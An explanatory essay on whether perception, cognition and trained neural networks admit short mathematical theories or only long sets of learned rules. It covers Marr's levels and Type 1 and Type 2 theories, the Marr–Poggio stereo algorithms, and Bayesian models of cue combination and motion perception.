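# Clean theories or collections of learned rules: how far perception, thought and trained networks can be explained mathematically

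## What it means to explain a system that processes information

Eyes, brains, cash registers and language models all take in signals and turn them into something else, such as a recognised face, a total or a sentence. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about what an explanation of such a system should look like. Some expect a short mathematical theory of what the system computes and why, while others expect a long list of overlapping rules, built up by evolution and experience, that nobody can shorten without losing the behaviour. In 1977 David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT until his death in 1980, called the first a Type 1 theory and the second a Type 2 theory. A Type 2 theory applies when many processes act at once and their interaction is its own simplest description.

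Reading a smudged word is a small case on which both sides have worked in detail. Suppose ink covers part of a four-letter word. W, O and R are plain, and what remains of the last letter could belong to an R or a K. An English reader sees WORK at a glance. On the account that Norris (2006), in *The Bayesian reader*, gives of word recognition, one principle is enough: readers behave as optimal decision makers. For each candidate they weigh how well the marks fit it against how likely it was to appear in the first place:

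P(word | marks) ∝ P(marks | word) × P(word)

WORR fits the marks as well as WORK does, but WORR is not a word, so its prior probability is close to zero and WORK is the more probable reading.

The rival account is closer to a thousand habits, almost literally. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, built a computer model with one node for every word in its vocabulary and one for every letter in each of four positions. The original version held 1,179 four-letter words, according to *Context Effects in Letter Perception*, which describes a smaller teaching version. Letters on the page excite the nodes for words that contain them and inhibit the rest. Word nodes inhibit one another and excite the nodes for their own letters. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, ran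 this model on the smudged WORK. At first, the activation of the R and K nodes for the last position rose together. Only WORK matched an active letter in all four positions, so its node suppressed the other words, and its feedback raised K's activation above R's.

The model can also identify ambiguous letters in strings it has never stored. Given YEAD with a second letter that could be E or F, it selects E, consistent with the rules of English spelling. McClelland and Rumelhart described this as apparently rule-governed performance "without any actual rules". The stored words YEAR, BEAD, DEAD, HEAD and READ each match part of the string, and although none matches strongly enough to win, together they support the E.

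Knowledge of words seems to change how much of a letter people take in, rather than just helping them guess a missing letter afterwards. In an experiment published in 1969, Reicher flashed a word, covered it with a pattern, and asked which of two letters had appeared in one position. Both letters would complete a word (K and D after WOR, for example), so people could not choose between them just by knowing the vocabulary. They still did better with letters in words than with letters shown alone.

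McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, pointed out that network units of a common kind compute Bayesian probabilities exactly if their connection strengths equal the logarithms of the right probabilities. The principle and the habits could therefore both be true accounts of one system, as answers to different questions. The result does not establish whether a reader's brain has such connections.

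### Marr's three levels

Marr's way of separating such questions has become standard in the study of the mind. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) explained it with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level of explanation covers what a cash register does and why. It adds, taking pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately shouldn't change the total, and an item bought and returned should cost zero. Marr called it a theorem that these conditions define addition. They are not quite enough, because a shop that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would satisfy all four but charge $1.26 for two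 one-dollar items. One more condition would rule this out, for instance that a one-cent item raises any bill by one cent. The mistake doesn't undermine Marr's argument that the demands of a task can determine the computation before anyone looks inside the machine.

The middle level describes how the computation is done. The designer chooses a representation, a system of symbols that makes some information explicit and other information less obvious. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, which show its powers of ten, 100101 in binary, which shows its powers of two, and XXXVII in Roman numerals, which make multiplication hard. The designer also chooses an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure on those symbols, such as adding the last digits first and carrying when the sum passes 9. The bottom level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil and a register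 full of transistors may follow the same algorithm using very different materials.

Marr held that the three levels of analysis constrain one another only loosely, and that some phenomena are explained mainly at one level. The afterimage that follows a stare at a light bulb, for example, is explained mostly by the hardware of the eye. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to flip between two orientations, must include nerve cells that switch between two stable states. But Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that didn't also mention that two solid shapes fit the drawing equally well.

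Marr listed four levels of explanation before reducing them to three. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, traced the scheme to long discussions with Marr in the spring of 1976. Poggio and Werner Reichardt had already distinguished three levels in their work on the fly's visual system: cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. That August, Marr (1976) listed four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with one for mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories between the algorithm and the basic components. The joint essay by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, has the same four. *Vision* has three, with a single level for the hardware.

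The 1976 paper also contains the best short demonstration that one computation can have many procedures. The Fourier transform takes a signal, such as a stretch of recorded sound, and gives the strength and phase of each frequency in it. For N samples x₀ to x_{N−1}, the whole definition is

X_k = Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N−1.

Applying this formula directly takes N multiplications for each of N frequencies, or about a million for 1,024 samples. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into even-numbered and odd-numbered ones, transforms each half by the same method, and combines the results. The number of operations grows roughly as N log₂ N, so 1,024 samples take about ten thousand. A laser, a photographic plate and a lens produce every point of the transform at once, without arithmetic. Marr observed that the sensible choice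 of method depends on the available hardware, such as a digital memory or a laser.

Marr and Poggio faced the problem of telling which procedure a brain uses when they studied stereo vision, in which the brain recovers depth by matching marks in the left eye's image to marks in the right eye's. Their theory of the task relied on the facts that a mark on a surface is in one place at a time and that depth changes smoothly except at the edges of objects. They wrote two matching algorithms for this theory, one in 1976 and one in 1979, and evidence from human viewers convinced them that the brain does not use the first. Algorithms that give the same answers in ordinary conditions tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter limits the information they receive, so errors can reveal which procedure is in use.

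McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argued that Marr's scheme is flawed because moving down a level mixes two changes. One is a change of grain, from large components to the smaller ones that make them up. The other is a change from what a part does in its surroundings to what it is in itself. These changes need not occur together. For example, the same air valve is a choke above a carburettor's fuel jets and a throttle below them, but its size is the same in both places. There is also no reason to expect exactly three grains. A computer may run an accounting program written in one language, which runs on instructions written in another, which run on circuits. McClamrock therefore left investigation to determine the number of levels, and asked three kinds of question about each: how the structure works, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what carries out its basic steps.

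This matters for the argument over clean theories because "the procedure inside the system" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the level of detail. In the word-reading model, the rule for updating a single node takes a few lines, but the list of nodes and connections has many thousands of entries. A coarser description, "it favours strings that look like English", is short but only approximate. McClamrock thought that psychologists had already wasted effort on a dispute of this kind. When McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) offered a network model of memory in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, the psychologist Donald Broadbent answered that it described mere implementation, and the two sides argued over whose model occupied the algorithmic level. If there are several such levels, both models may be algorithmic. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015),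 in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, defend the original three levels, but as perspectives that each contribute something the others lack, which is close to McClamrock's repair.

### What a neural network learns

The word-reading model is a neural network, made of many simple units that each add up the signals they receive and pass on a signal of their own. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. The designers of the 1981 model laid out the connections by hand, but in present-day networks a training program finds the weights. It usually starts with random weights, feeds in an example and measures how far the output is from the desired answer. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error,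 and changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, suppose a network with a single weight, w = 0.5, should turn an input of 2 into 3. It outputs 1, so the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is −8, and a step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 1.3. The output is now 2.6 and the squared error 0.16. A language model is trained the same way, but with billions of weights, and its first task is usually to predict the next piece of a text. When training stops, everything the network has learned is stored in its weights.

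### Three things that can be short

The description length of a behaviour or a mechanism measures how short a theory of it can be. It is the size of the shortest statement from which someone could reproduce the behaviour or mechanism. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, but the results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly have none shorter than the full list. Mathematicians have proved that no general method finds the shortest description, so failing to find a clean theory after a long search is evidence that none exists, but not proof.

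People who argue about clean theories often conflate three claims: that the task has a short mathematical statement, that the procedure inside the system is short, and that the process which produced the system is short. The first and third can be true when the second is false. Suppose an assistant has worked at a shop counter for ten years. Her task is addition, the same as the register's, but she seldom adds. She remembers that a coffee and a bun come to $5.40 and two coffees to $7.80. She rounds prices ending in 99 up to the next dollar and subtracts the extra cents at the end. She carries digits on paper only for unusual orders. A full account of her procedure would be long because it would have to list the remembered totals, and no formula yields that list, since it depends on what her customers happened to order. Yet she acquired the procedure in a simple way, by remembering whatever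 came up often.

The register beside her performs the same task but needs a different explanation. Its adding circuit is compact, but the history that produced it includes centuries of arithmetic and decades of electronics. If the task includes knowing the price list on the wall, even the task cannot be reduced to a short rule, because a newcomer cannot work out what a bun costs from any principle.

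The rule "keep what comes up often" reproduces the assistant's habits only if one also supplies her ten years of customers. Likewise, one can specify a trained network completely by its training program, its random starting weights and its data. The program may fill a few pages, while the data run to trillions of words. Anyone who calls learning simple therefore has to say whether they are counting the experience as well as the learning rule.

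Poggio thought learning and evolution important enough to add a level for each above Marr's top level. He wrote that one could argue that a description of the learning algorithm and its starting assumptions is deeper than the details of what the system learns. His colleague Keith Nishihara replied, in a remark Poggio printed with the paper, that learning has its own mathematical theory, algorithms and physical mechanisms. Nishihara's arrangement is more useful here because it lets us ask Marr's questions separately about the learner and about what it learns, and the answers can differ.

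One reason a system might carry a long inventory for a task with a short description is to reduce search, which means trying alternative interpretations or actions until one fits. If all four letters of a word were illegible, a reader would have 26⁴, or 456,976, strings to consider; considering only the 1,179 words in the early model cuts that number by a factor of nearly 400. A system can also reduce the work by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives a good answer in common cases but can fail in others. Reichardt and Poggio found that a housefly's turning response depends on little more than the angle at which a small moving patch appears and how fast that angle changes. The rule's built-in settings suit chasing another fly a few inches away, but, as Marr noted, they also send the fly after falling leaves or a distant elephant. Since this rule has just two terms, finding a heuristic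 in an animal does not by itself show that a clean description is out of reach.

### Three kinds of redundancy

"Redundancy" causes confusion in this debate because writers apply the word to the input, to stored knowledge and to machinery. The input is redundant when one can predict part of the signal from the rest. Richard Warren showed in 1970 how far listeners rely on this by playing them the word "legislature" with a click in place of the s. McClelland and colleagues recount that people not only recognised the word but heard the missing sound, and had trouble telling where the click had been. Redundancy of this sort suits a theory of optimal inference, since a perceiver can recover a lost piece of the input when it is predictable.

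A redundant rule is stored knowledge that the system could also derive from something more general it knows. The shop assistant's remembered total of $5.40 is an example, since she knows both prices and can add. Such rules add to what she has stored without changing the totals she gives, so an observer who sees only correct totals cannot tell whether she remembers or calculates them.

A backup mechanism is a part that does, or can take over, the work of another part. Someone who closes one eye loses the difference between the two eyes' images but still judges depth from shading and from the way near things shift against far ones as the head moves. Backups make the results of ablation, a common kind of experiment, hard to interpret. Researchers remove or blank out part of a network to see what depends on it. If performance doesn't drop, the part may have been unused, or it may have been doing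 the work until another part took over.

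## Marr's case for looking for a clean theory first

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the two types of theory as part of his advice on choosing research problems. The field was sixteen years old by his count, and he thought that few of the researchers who wrote its early programs had formulated a solvable problem. For him, a proper result meant isolating a problem, stating what a system must compute and why, writing an algorithm that computes it, and showing that the algorithm works. A problem has a Type 1 theory when researchers can state what must be computed and why before they settle how to compute it.

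Marr wanted such theories mainly because they last. Once a theory is established, he wrote, it "never has to be done again", like a result in mathematics. Shmuel Winograd had just published a faster way of computing the Fourier transform, and Marr remarked that it shed no new light on what a Fourier transform is. A program without a theory has no permanent part, and a better program replaces it.

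Marr was vaguer about what makes a theory adequate. "Take the opponent's king" states the goal of chess, but nobody would accept it as a theory of how to play. He compared the judgement to a mathematician's sense of whether a result is a substantial new theorem, and was content to leave its basis unspecified. This omission matters more than he allowed, because two people can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether a short description of it is good enough to count as a theory.

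A clean theory may not exist. In a Type 2 case many processes act together, and any simplified account has to leave some of them out. If each process is decisive at some moment, as Marr thought might be true of the forces that fold a protein, every simplified account will fail somewhere. In a footnote, Marr described a spectrum of possibilities between the two types. Physicists can usually study electrical forces without thinking about gravity, because the two act independently under normal conditions, but some processes involve several influences of about equal importance. Marr saw both types in his own work. With Keith Nishihara he had proposed that the visual system represents solid shapes by something like stick figures, which he considered a clean theory, but some of the steps needed to derive a stick figure from an image looked to him "intractably of Type 2".

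### Two opposite mistakes

Marr thought the main difficulty of the field was that nobody can be sure whether a problem has a Type 1 theory until someone finds one. Researchers can therefore make two kinds of mistake.

Most programs of the time were Type 2 theories by default. Writing a large program takes many small decisions, and Marr worried that the few that mattered would get lost among them. A programmer could then have the idea behind a clean theory somewhere in the code and never notice it. He thought this danger was greatest when people took on an advanced problem, such as understanding stories, before anyone had developed the concepts a theory of it would need.

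The opposite mistake is to keep looking for a clean theory where there isn't one. Marr's example was how vision separates a figure from its background. He suspected that people had given one name to several different problems. Solving them would mean building in many facts about how solid, cohesive matter tends to look, and he thought researchers would just have to "sort them out one by one", with each addition improving the performance of the whole. Evolution had presumably worked this way, adding new abilities as they helped an animal to survive, and there was no reason for them all to rest on a single principle. Marr also warned that a clean theory can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about its causes, and he suspected this was true of the leading theories of texture vision and grammar.

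Marr argued that since the only virtue of a Type 2 theory may be that it works, "it is interesting only if it does". He wanted evidence that no clean theory was available, and then a program that performed well. He judged nearly all of the field's early work either too simple to be an interesting Type 1 theory or too clumsy to be a successful Type 2 one. The only exception he could think of was David Waltz's program for interpreting line drawings.

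That standard is much easier to meet now. Linton, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, point out that neural networks reached human levels of object recognition by going straight from the pixels to the object. They skipped the description of three-dimensional surfaces that researchers in 1966 had thought indispensable. Marr would have had to call these networks interesting. But they don't prove that object recognition lacks a clean theory, because he expected clean theories to be hidden in large systems that work.

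Marr advised starting with problems that probably have Type 1 solutions, and looking for them among the things people do fluently and without thinking. He couldn't see how people would do these things so reliably "if there were no sound underlying method". He advised against chess and mental arithmetic, where human skill seems to rest on a huge base of knowledge. He wrote that people who do mental arithmetic are doing something well, "but it is not arithmetic". The shop assistant who remembers her totals fits this description. But she is also fast and seldom wrong about a coffee and a bun, and her only method is memory, so fluency is only a weak reason to look for a clean theory.

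### The theory of stereo vision

One of Marr's examples of a Type 1 theory was the account of stereo vision he had developed with Poggio. It starts from the fact that the two eyes see a scene from slightly different places, so the relative positions of near and far things differ between the two images. For example, a finger in front of the face seems to jump against the wall behind it when a person looks with one eye and then the other. The brain uses this difference, called disparity, to estimate depth.

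The brain must find the same point of the scene in both images before it can measure a disparity. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, identified this matching as the hard part of the problem. The psychologist Béla Julesz had shown that people can do it without recognising any objects. He made pairs of patterns that look like random dots to each eye alone but form shapes at different depths when each eye sees one of the pair. Any dot in one pattern could match many dots in the other. Even a row of four dots in each pattern allows 16 pairings, only four of which are correct.

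Marr and Poggio reduced the possibilities by turning the two physical facts behind their theory into rules for matching:

- Uniqueness: each item in each image has at most one disparity, since it stands for something in a single place.
- Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, since surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer and the edges of objects take up only a small part of an image.

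The items have to be marks that belong to a surface, such as edges and lines, rather than individual points of brightness. Marr and Poggio explained why with the example of a goldfish in a bowl. A single point in the image may contain light from both the fish and the glass, so it has no single depth, but a sharp change in brightness usually comes from only one of them.

In the clean theory, the task is to match the marks in the two images so that both rules hold. The theory does not specify how a brain or a computer should find such a matching.

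Marr and Poggio's first procedure was a network with one node for every possible match. A node is on (1) while the network accepts that match and off (0) while it rejects it. At the start, every node that pairs a dot in the left image with a dot in the right image is on, including all the false matches. Then all the nodes change together, round after round, according to the rule that Marr and Poggio gave:

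C_{n+1}(x, y, d) = σ[ Σ_S C_n − ε Σ_O C_n + C_0(x, y, d) ]

Here C_n(x, y, d) is the state, after n rounds, of the node for horizontal position x, vertical position y and disparity d. The first sum applies the continuity rule. It counts the active nodes in S, a small disc of neighbouring positions with the same disparity, so a match gains support when the marks around it lie at the same depth. The second sum applies the uniqueness rule. It counts the active nodes in O, the set of rival matches that would give the same mark in the left or right image a different disparity, and each one lowers the node's total by ε. C_0 is the node's initial state, so the original images continue to affect every round. The function σ gives 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

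A row of four evenly spaced dots on a flat board can show how the rule works. If both eyes converge on the board, the dots occupy positions 1 to 4 in each image and every correct match has disparity 0. All 16 nodes start on. In this example, S contains all the other matches with the same disparity, ε is 0.25 and the threshold is 2, values that suit such a small network. Every match has six rivals, three for its left dot and three for its right dot, which together subtract 6 × 0.25 = 1.5.

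| Disparity | Number of matches | Support | Rivals | Starting state | Total | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | −1.5 | +1 | 2.5 | on |
| 1 in either direction | 6 | 2 | −1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | off |
| 2 in either direction | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | +1 | 0.5 | off |
| 3 in either direction | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 | off |

After one round, only the four correct matches are on. In the next round, each of them has a support of 3, no active rivals and a starting value of 1, for a total of 4, so it stays on. Each rejected match has no support and two active rivals, for a total of 0.5, so it stays off. The network has settled on an answer that obeys both rules, although no node received input from all the others.

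The network takes longer on real patterns. Marr and Poggio ran it on a pair of random-dot patterns that showed a stack of tiers like an upside-down wedding cake. They made S a disc five dots across and set ε to 2 and the threshold to 3, and the network found the tiers in 14 rounds. The same settings worked when dots filled anywhere from half to less than a tenth of the pattern. The network had nodes for only seven disparities, from −3 to +3, so it treated a pair of patterns with a disparity of 6 as unrelated noise.

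The paper also contains some evidence for Marr's advice. In 1975, P. Dev and J. I. Nelson had published stereo models in which detectors for different disparities inhibited one another. According to Marr and Poggio, neither had formulated the problem the detectors were supposed to solve, so their models placed inhibition between the wrong detectors and apparently failed to give a satisfactory algorithm. If so, Dev and Nelson had most of the mechanism and lacked only the theory, though Marr and Poggio were judging competing models that they wanted to replace.

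### The same theory with a new procedure

Three years later, Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, repeated the physical facts and the two rules in almost the same words but proposed a completely different way of applying the rules.

They had concluded that the first procedure fits human viewers badly. It needs detectors for a wide range of disparities, and with these it can in principle solve a random-dot pattern without eye movements, which seem to be important to people. People can also combine the two images when one is badly out of focus, and some can when one is 15 per cent larger than the other. While their eyes are still, they can fuse only a small range of disparities, which is surprising for a system with elaborate machinery for eliminating false matches. Also, nobody had shown that procedures of the 1976 kind worked on photographs of natural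 scenes.

The new procedure prevents most false matches. In a blurred image only the coarse edges remain, far apart, so a search over a fairly wide range of disparities turns up few wrong candidates. Marr and Poggio therefore passed each image through filters of four sizes. The system locates edges in the output of a large filter and looks for edges in the other image where brightness changes in the same direction. It uses the resulting rough estimate of depth to turn the eyes inward or outward until the remaining disparity is small enough for the finer filters, which are precise but have a short range. At the centre of gaze the largest filters cover about 12 minutes of arc in either direction with a precision of about 40 seconds of arc. (A minute is a sixtieth of a degree, and a second is a sixtieth of a minute.) The smallest cover about 3 minutes with a precision of about 10 seconds. As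 the system finds depths, it stores them in a memory that Marr called the 2½-D sketch.

Marr and Poggio calculated that if the search extends one filter width in each direction, about half of the edges have only one candidate match, the correct one. Most of the others have two, one nearer than the point on which the eyes converge and one farther away. The system selects the one that agrees with neighbouring edges that had only one candidate.

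The system still depends on both rules. It accepts a match without further checks when there is only one candidate, which is safe only if uniqueness holds. It relies on continuity when it uses neighbouring matches to resolve an ambiguous one, and when it uses coarse edges to guide eye movements, because those movements must also bring the fine detail around the edges into range.

In 1979 Marr and Poggio listed predictions for experimenters to test, and marked those whose failure would disprove their account. One concerned the largest disparity that people can fuse without moving their eyes. The two rules would have survived even if that prediction had failed. If people could fuse disparities well beyond a filter's width, Marr and Poggio wrote, something like the 1976 network might be operating within each filter size after all. The rules are a fair illustration of a theory that never has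 to be done again, but on their own they explain rather little about human viewers, because they apply equally to a pair of cameras and no measurement of human viewers counts against them. The account of human vision consists of the filters, the memory and the eye movements, and is much longer than two rules. Marr and Poggio expected the underlying nerve circuits to be messier still, because of "the vagaries of natural evolution".

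The rules also depend on assumptions about the world that can fail. Two thin poles can line up so that one hides the other from the left eye but not from the right. The single mark in the left image then matches two marks in the right image, which breaks the uniqueness rule. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* observes that this rule relies on surfaces generally being opaque, and argues that a stereo system has to balance the effectiveness of any such constraint against flexibility. The best balance may differ between species and between situations. The inference from "each mark is in one place" to "each mark has one match" may be as secure as Marr hoped, but researchers still have to check how often the premise is good enough for a given animal.

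### Whether it is the right question

A theory of vision can be correct about a task that human vision doesn't perform. Marr described vision as finding out from images what is present in the world and where it is, and he took this to require an accurate description of shapes. The American psychologist James Gibson had argued that vision exists to guide action in an animal's environment. Warren (2012), in *Does this computational theory solve the right problem?*, develops Gibson's view into an objection to Marr. Warren argues that people reliably perceive qualitative shape, such as where a surface has hills, dales and ridges, but do not recover Euclidean shape, with its true lengths and angles.

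People make large and regular mistakes about depth. Linton and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnston in which people saw a cylinder only through disparity and adjusted it until its depth seemed in proportion to its height. From 53.5 centimetres away they made it too shallow, so its depth must have looked exaggerated. From 214 centimetres they made it too deep. Errors like these persist when viewers have other cues to shape. It is also doubtful that an accurate model would help much. In the same collection, Levine and Shah argue that a robot finding its way outdoors needs to know where it can go, which geometry doesn't reveal, since tall grass can be mistaken for a barrier and mud that looks like a flat surface may be impassable.

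A defender of Marr can answer that Warren's objection is a dispute within Marr's scheme. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, divides such a theory into the "what", which is the function the system computes, and the "why", which explains how that function suits the task. Warren is objecting to Marr's "why", but Marr himself insisted that people ask that question. According to *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, he found only two existing theories that addressed it, Gibson's and Noam Chomsky's theory of what speakers know about their language. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* makes Gibson's ideas mathematically precise and concludes that the visual surroundings contain complete information for seeing objects as separate, lasting things. If that is right, Gibson's followers are offering another clean theory in place of Marr's,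 rather than a list of habits.

The stereo theory in particular may be untouched. For small disparities, geometry gives

depth ≈ disparity × (viewing distance)² / separation of the eyes

To turn disparity into depth, a viewer needs to know how far away the object is. Johnston's far distance was four times the near one, so the same depth produced about a sixteenth of the disparity at the far distance. The two rules are a theory only of how marks are matched. A viewer who matched every mark correctly would still make exactly the errors Johnston found if they overestimated the near distance and underestimated the far one.

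This defends less than Marr claimed, since he believed that vision goes on to build an accurate description of solid shapes. Linton and colleagues also report experiments in which people's judgements of depth, slant and curvature disagreed with one another. A single wrong estimate of distance should distort all three consistently, so these results are harder to explain and look more like the product of several processes whose outputs are never reconciled. However, guiding action can't consist only of responding to what is in view. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* points out that animals retrieve objects they can't currently see, which requires some kind of stored representation.

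The defence becomes too easy if its supporters can choose a new goal for vision whenever the old one fails. Linton and colleagues list nine proposals for what human 3D vision does if it doesn't recover true measurements, and with that many options, some clean theory will always seem possible. A proposed goal is credible when it predicts errors that nobody had looked for. *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes an example from work by von der Emde and colleagues on an African fish that senses nearby objects with a weak electric field. An object casts a kind of electric shadow on the fish's skin, and the steepness of the shadow's edge divided by its peak strength indicates distance for objects of almost any size, shape or material. The exception is a perfect metal sphere, which at 3 centimetres produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5, so a fish that relied on the ratio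 should misjudge the sphere's distance by 1.5 centimetres. When the researchers tested the fish with spheres and cubes, its judgements shifted by that amount.

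## Perception and thought as optimal inference

Most clean theories since Marr's have taken one form. Researchers work out what the best possible use of uncertain evidence would be, then test whether people perceive or decide in that way. Norris's account of the smudged word is a theory of this kind. Psychologists call the imaginary perceiver who makes the best use of the evidence an ideal observer, and they calculate what it would perceive from Bayes' rule:

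P(scene | image) = P(image | scene) × P(scene) / P(image)

The probability of a scene given an image depends on how likely that scene was to produce the image (the likelihood) and how common such scenes are (the prior). P(image) is the same for every scene, so the observer can ignore it when comparing scenes. For example, a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could equally well be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. If bumps and hollows are equally common and light comes from above nine times in ten, the bump is nine times as probable as the hollow. An observer who relies on this prior will get the shape wrong whenever the light comes from below.

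Hoffman and Singh (2012), in *Computational evolutionary perception*, place Bayesian analysis at Marr's top level because it doesn't specify the procedure. They also note that Bayes' rule gives a probability for every scene, whereas people usually see only one. Choosing one requires a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible error would be. On a path beside a cliff, for example, overestimating the distance to the edge can be fatal, while underestimating it can be harmless. An ideal observer model therefore needs a likelihood, a prior and a loss function, and much of the argument about these models concerns where the three come from.

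### Combining sight and touch

The theory is easiest to test when two senses measure the same thing. Suppose a ridge seems 56 mm high by sight and 50 mm by touch, and that errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and no height is more likely than another beforehand, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = w_S × sight + w_T × touch, where w_S = (1/σ_S²) / (1/σ_S² + 1/σ_T²) and w_T = 1 − w_S

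Here sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, so the best estimate is 54.8 mm. Its standard deviation is about 1.8 mm, smaller than that of either sense alone, so having a second sense can help even when neither has failed. Ernst (2006) noted that having two estimates also makes the system more robust, because one can substitute when the other is missing.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the rule in an experiment published in 2002. Four people judged the height of a bar about 55 mm tall, which they saw on a three-dimensional display and felt through motorised devices on the finger and thumb. By touch alone, they could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5 per cent. By sight alone, they could detect a difference of 4 per cent on a clean display and 20 per cent on the noisiest one. With those thresholds, the rule gives sight a weight of about 0.82 on the clean display and 0.15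 on the noisiest.

Ernst and Banks then made the seen and felt heights of a bar differ by up to 6 mm, and found which bar with matching heights seemed equally tall. People relied less on sight as the noise increased, by about the predicted amount, and their precision when using both senses was also close to predicted. Nobody noticed the conflict. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the second that each bar was present.

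This is strong evidence for the rule because the single-sense experiments supplied every number that the prediction needed, but it reveals little about how the brain carries out the rule. Ernst and Banks suggested that the brain could multiply the activity of two groups of neurons, one for each sense, without calculating a weight. They also thought that people might stop averaging the senses and disregard one if the two disagreed by much more than the 11 per cent tested in the experiment.

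### One estimator for moving patterns

Motion perception was a harder case because researchers already had several rules for it, none of which always worked. A straight edge seen through a small window reveals only its motion at right angles to itself, since sliding it along its length changes nothing visible. The visual system therefore has to combine information from several edges to find out how an object is moving. It might choose the one motion consistent with all the edges, average the motions that the edges reveal, or follow a feature such as a corner.

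Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, illustrated the problem with a rhombus sliding horizontally. A thin rhombus correctly seems to move horizontally at high contrast, but at low contrast it seems to move diagonally, as averaging would predict. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at both. Weiss and colleagues objected to explaining this by supposing that the brain switches rules, because a sufficiently complicated scheme for switching could fit any experiment.

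They replaced the rules with a single estimator that makes two assumptions: measurements are noisy, and slow motions are more common than fast ones. It chooses the velocity (v_x, v_y) that minimises

Σ (I_x v_x + I_y v_y + I_t)² + (σ/σ_p)² (v_x² + v_y²)

I_x and I_y measure how steeply brightness changes across and up the image, and I_t measures how quickly it changes over time at one point. The first term is zero when a velocity fully explains the changes in brightness. The second term penalizes speed, where σ is the amount of noise and σ_p is the spread of speeds in the prior. Only the ratio of σ to σ_p affects the answer, so the model has one free parameter. Lowering the contrast shrinks the first term but not the second, so the preference for slow motion has more influence.

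The table applies this formula to two rhombuses that move horizontally with their long axes tilted 40° from the horizontal. In this example, the squared brightness gradients along each pair of parallel sides add up to 100 times (σ/σ_p)² at high contrast, and to (σ/σ_p)² at a tenth of that contrast.

| Angle at which the sides meet | Error in direction at high contrast | Error at a tenth of the contrast |
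|---|---|---|
| 20° (thin) | 4° | 44° |
| 80° (fat) | 0.1° | 5° |

The sides of the thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they provide little evidence about motion along its length. When they are faint, a slow diagonal motion fits almost as well as the true motion, and the prior determines which one is perceived. The sides of the fat rhombus differ enough in orientation to establish the direction even when faint.

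Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, and the estimator matched their reports closely. Making the free parameter ten times larger or smaller did not change the pattern, and no value could have made the estimator predict more accurate reports for thin rhombuses than for fat ones. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review from 2013, lists eight motion effects that the model accounts for. In one, people who watch faint slanted lines get the vertical direction of motion backwards. Earlier researchers had explained this with separate mechanisms for lines and for their ends. In a commentary in the same issue as Weiss and colleagues' 2002 paper, Geisler wrote that the visual system might be closer to optimal than people had believed.

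The evidence for optimality was weaker than this list suggests. Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for the prior, and they set the free parameter by hand for each experiment. Even so, their single estimator was simpler than the several rules it replaced, and the theory was specific enough to be falsified.

### Fast patterns at low contrast

For a single grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, the estimator reduces to

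perceived speed = true speed × E / (E + r)

where E is the sum of the squared brightness gradients and r is (σ/σ_p)². If E is nine times r, the grating seems to move at 90 per cent of its true speed. At a third of the contrast E equals r, and it seems to move at half its true speed. The fraction is the same at all speeds, so a faint grating should always look slower than a strong one.

Peter Thompson had reported in 1982 that this stops being true above about 8 Hz (eight stripes passing a point each second), where faint gratings looked faster. He and Leland Stone failed to reproduce the reversal in 1992 and suspected a flaw in the earlier method. Weiss and colleagues cited this when they set the finding aside. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett found the reversal again in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast* (2005). Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès reported in *Contrast dependency and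 prior expectations in human speed perception* (2014) that it came at 3 to 4 degrees of visual angle per second for broad stripes but at 1.25 to 1.75 for narrow ones. A prior that depends only on speed does not explain this difference.

Thompson and colleagues proposed another model, in which perceived speed depends on the ratio between the responses of two channels, one tuned to fast changes and one to slow. At low speeds, a loss of contrast weakens the slow channel proportionately less, so the grating seems slower. At high speeds, it weakens the fast channel proportionately less, so the grating seems faster. This ratio model has no prior and is not presented as optimal, but it is about as short as the estimator, so we could reject the ideal observer here without needing a long list of habits to explain perceived speed.

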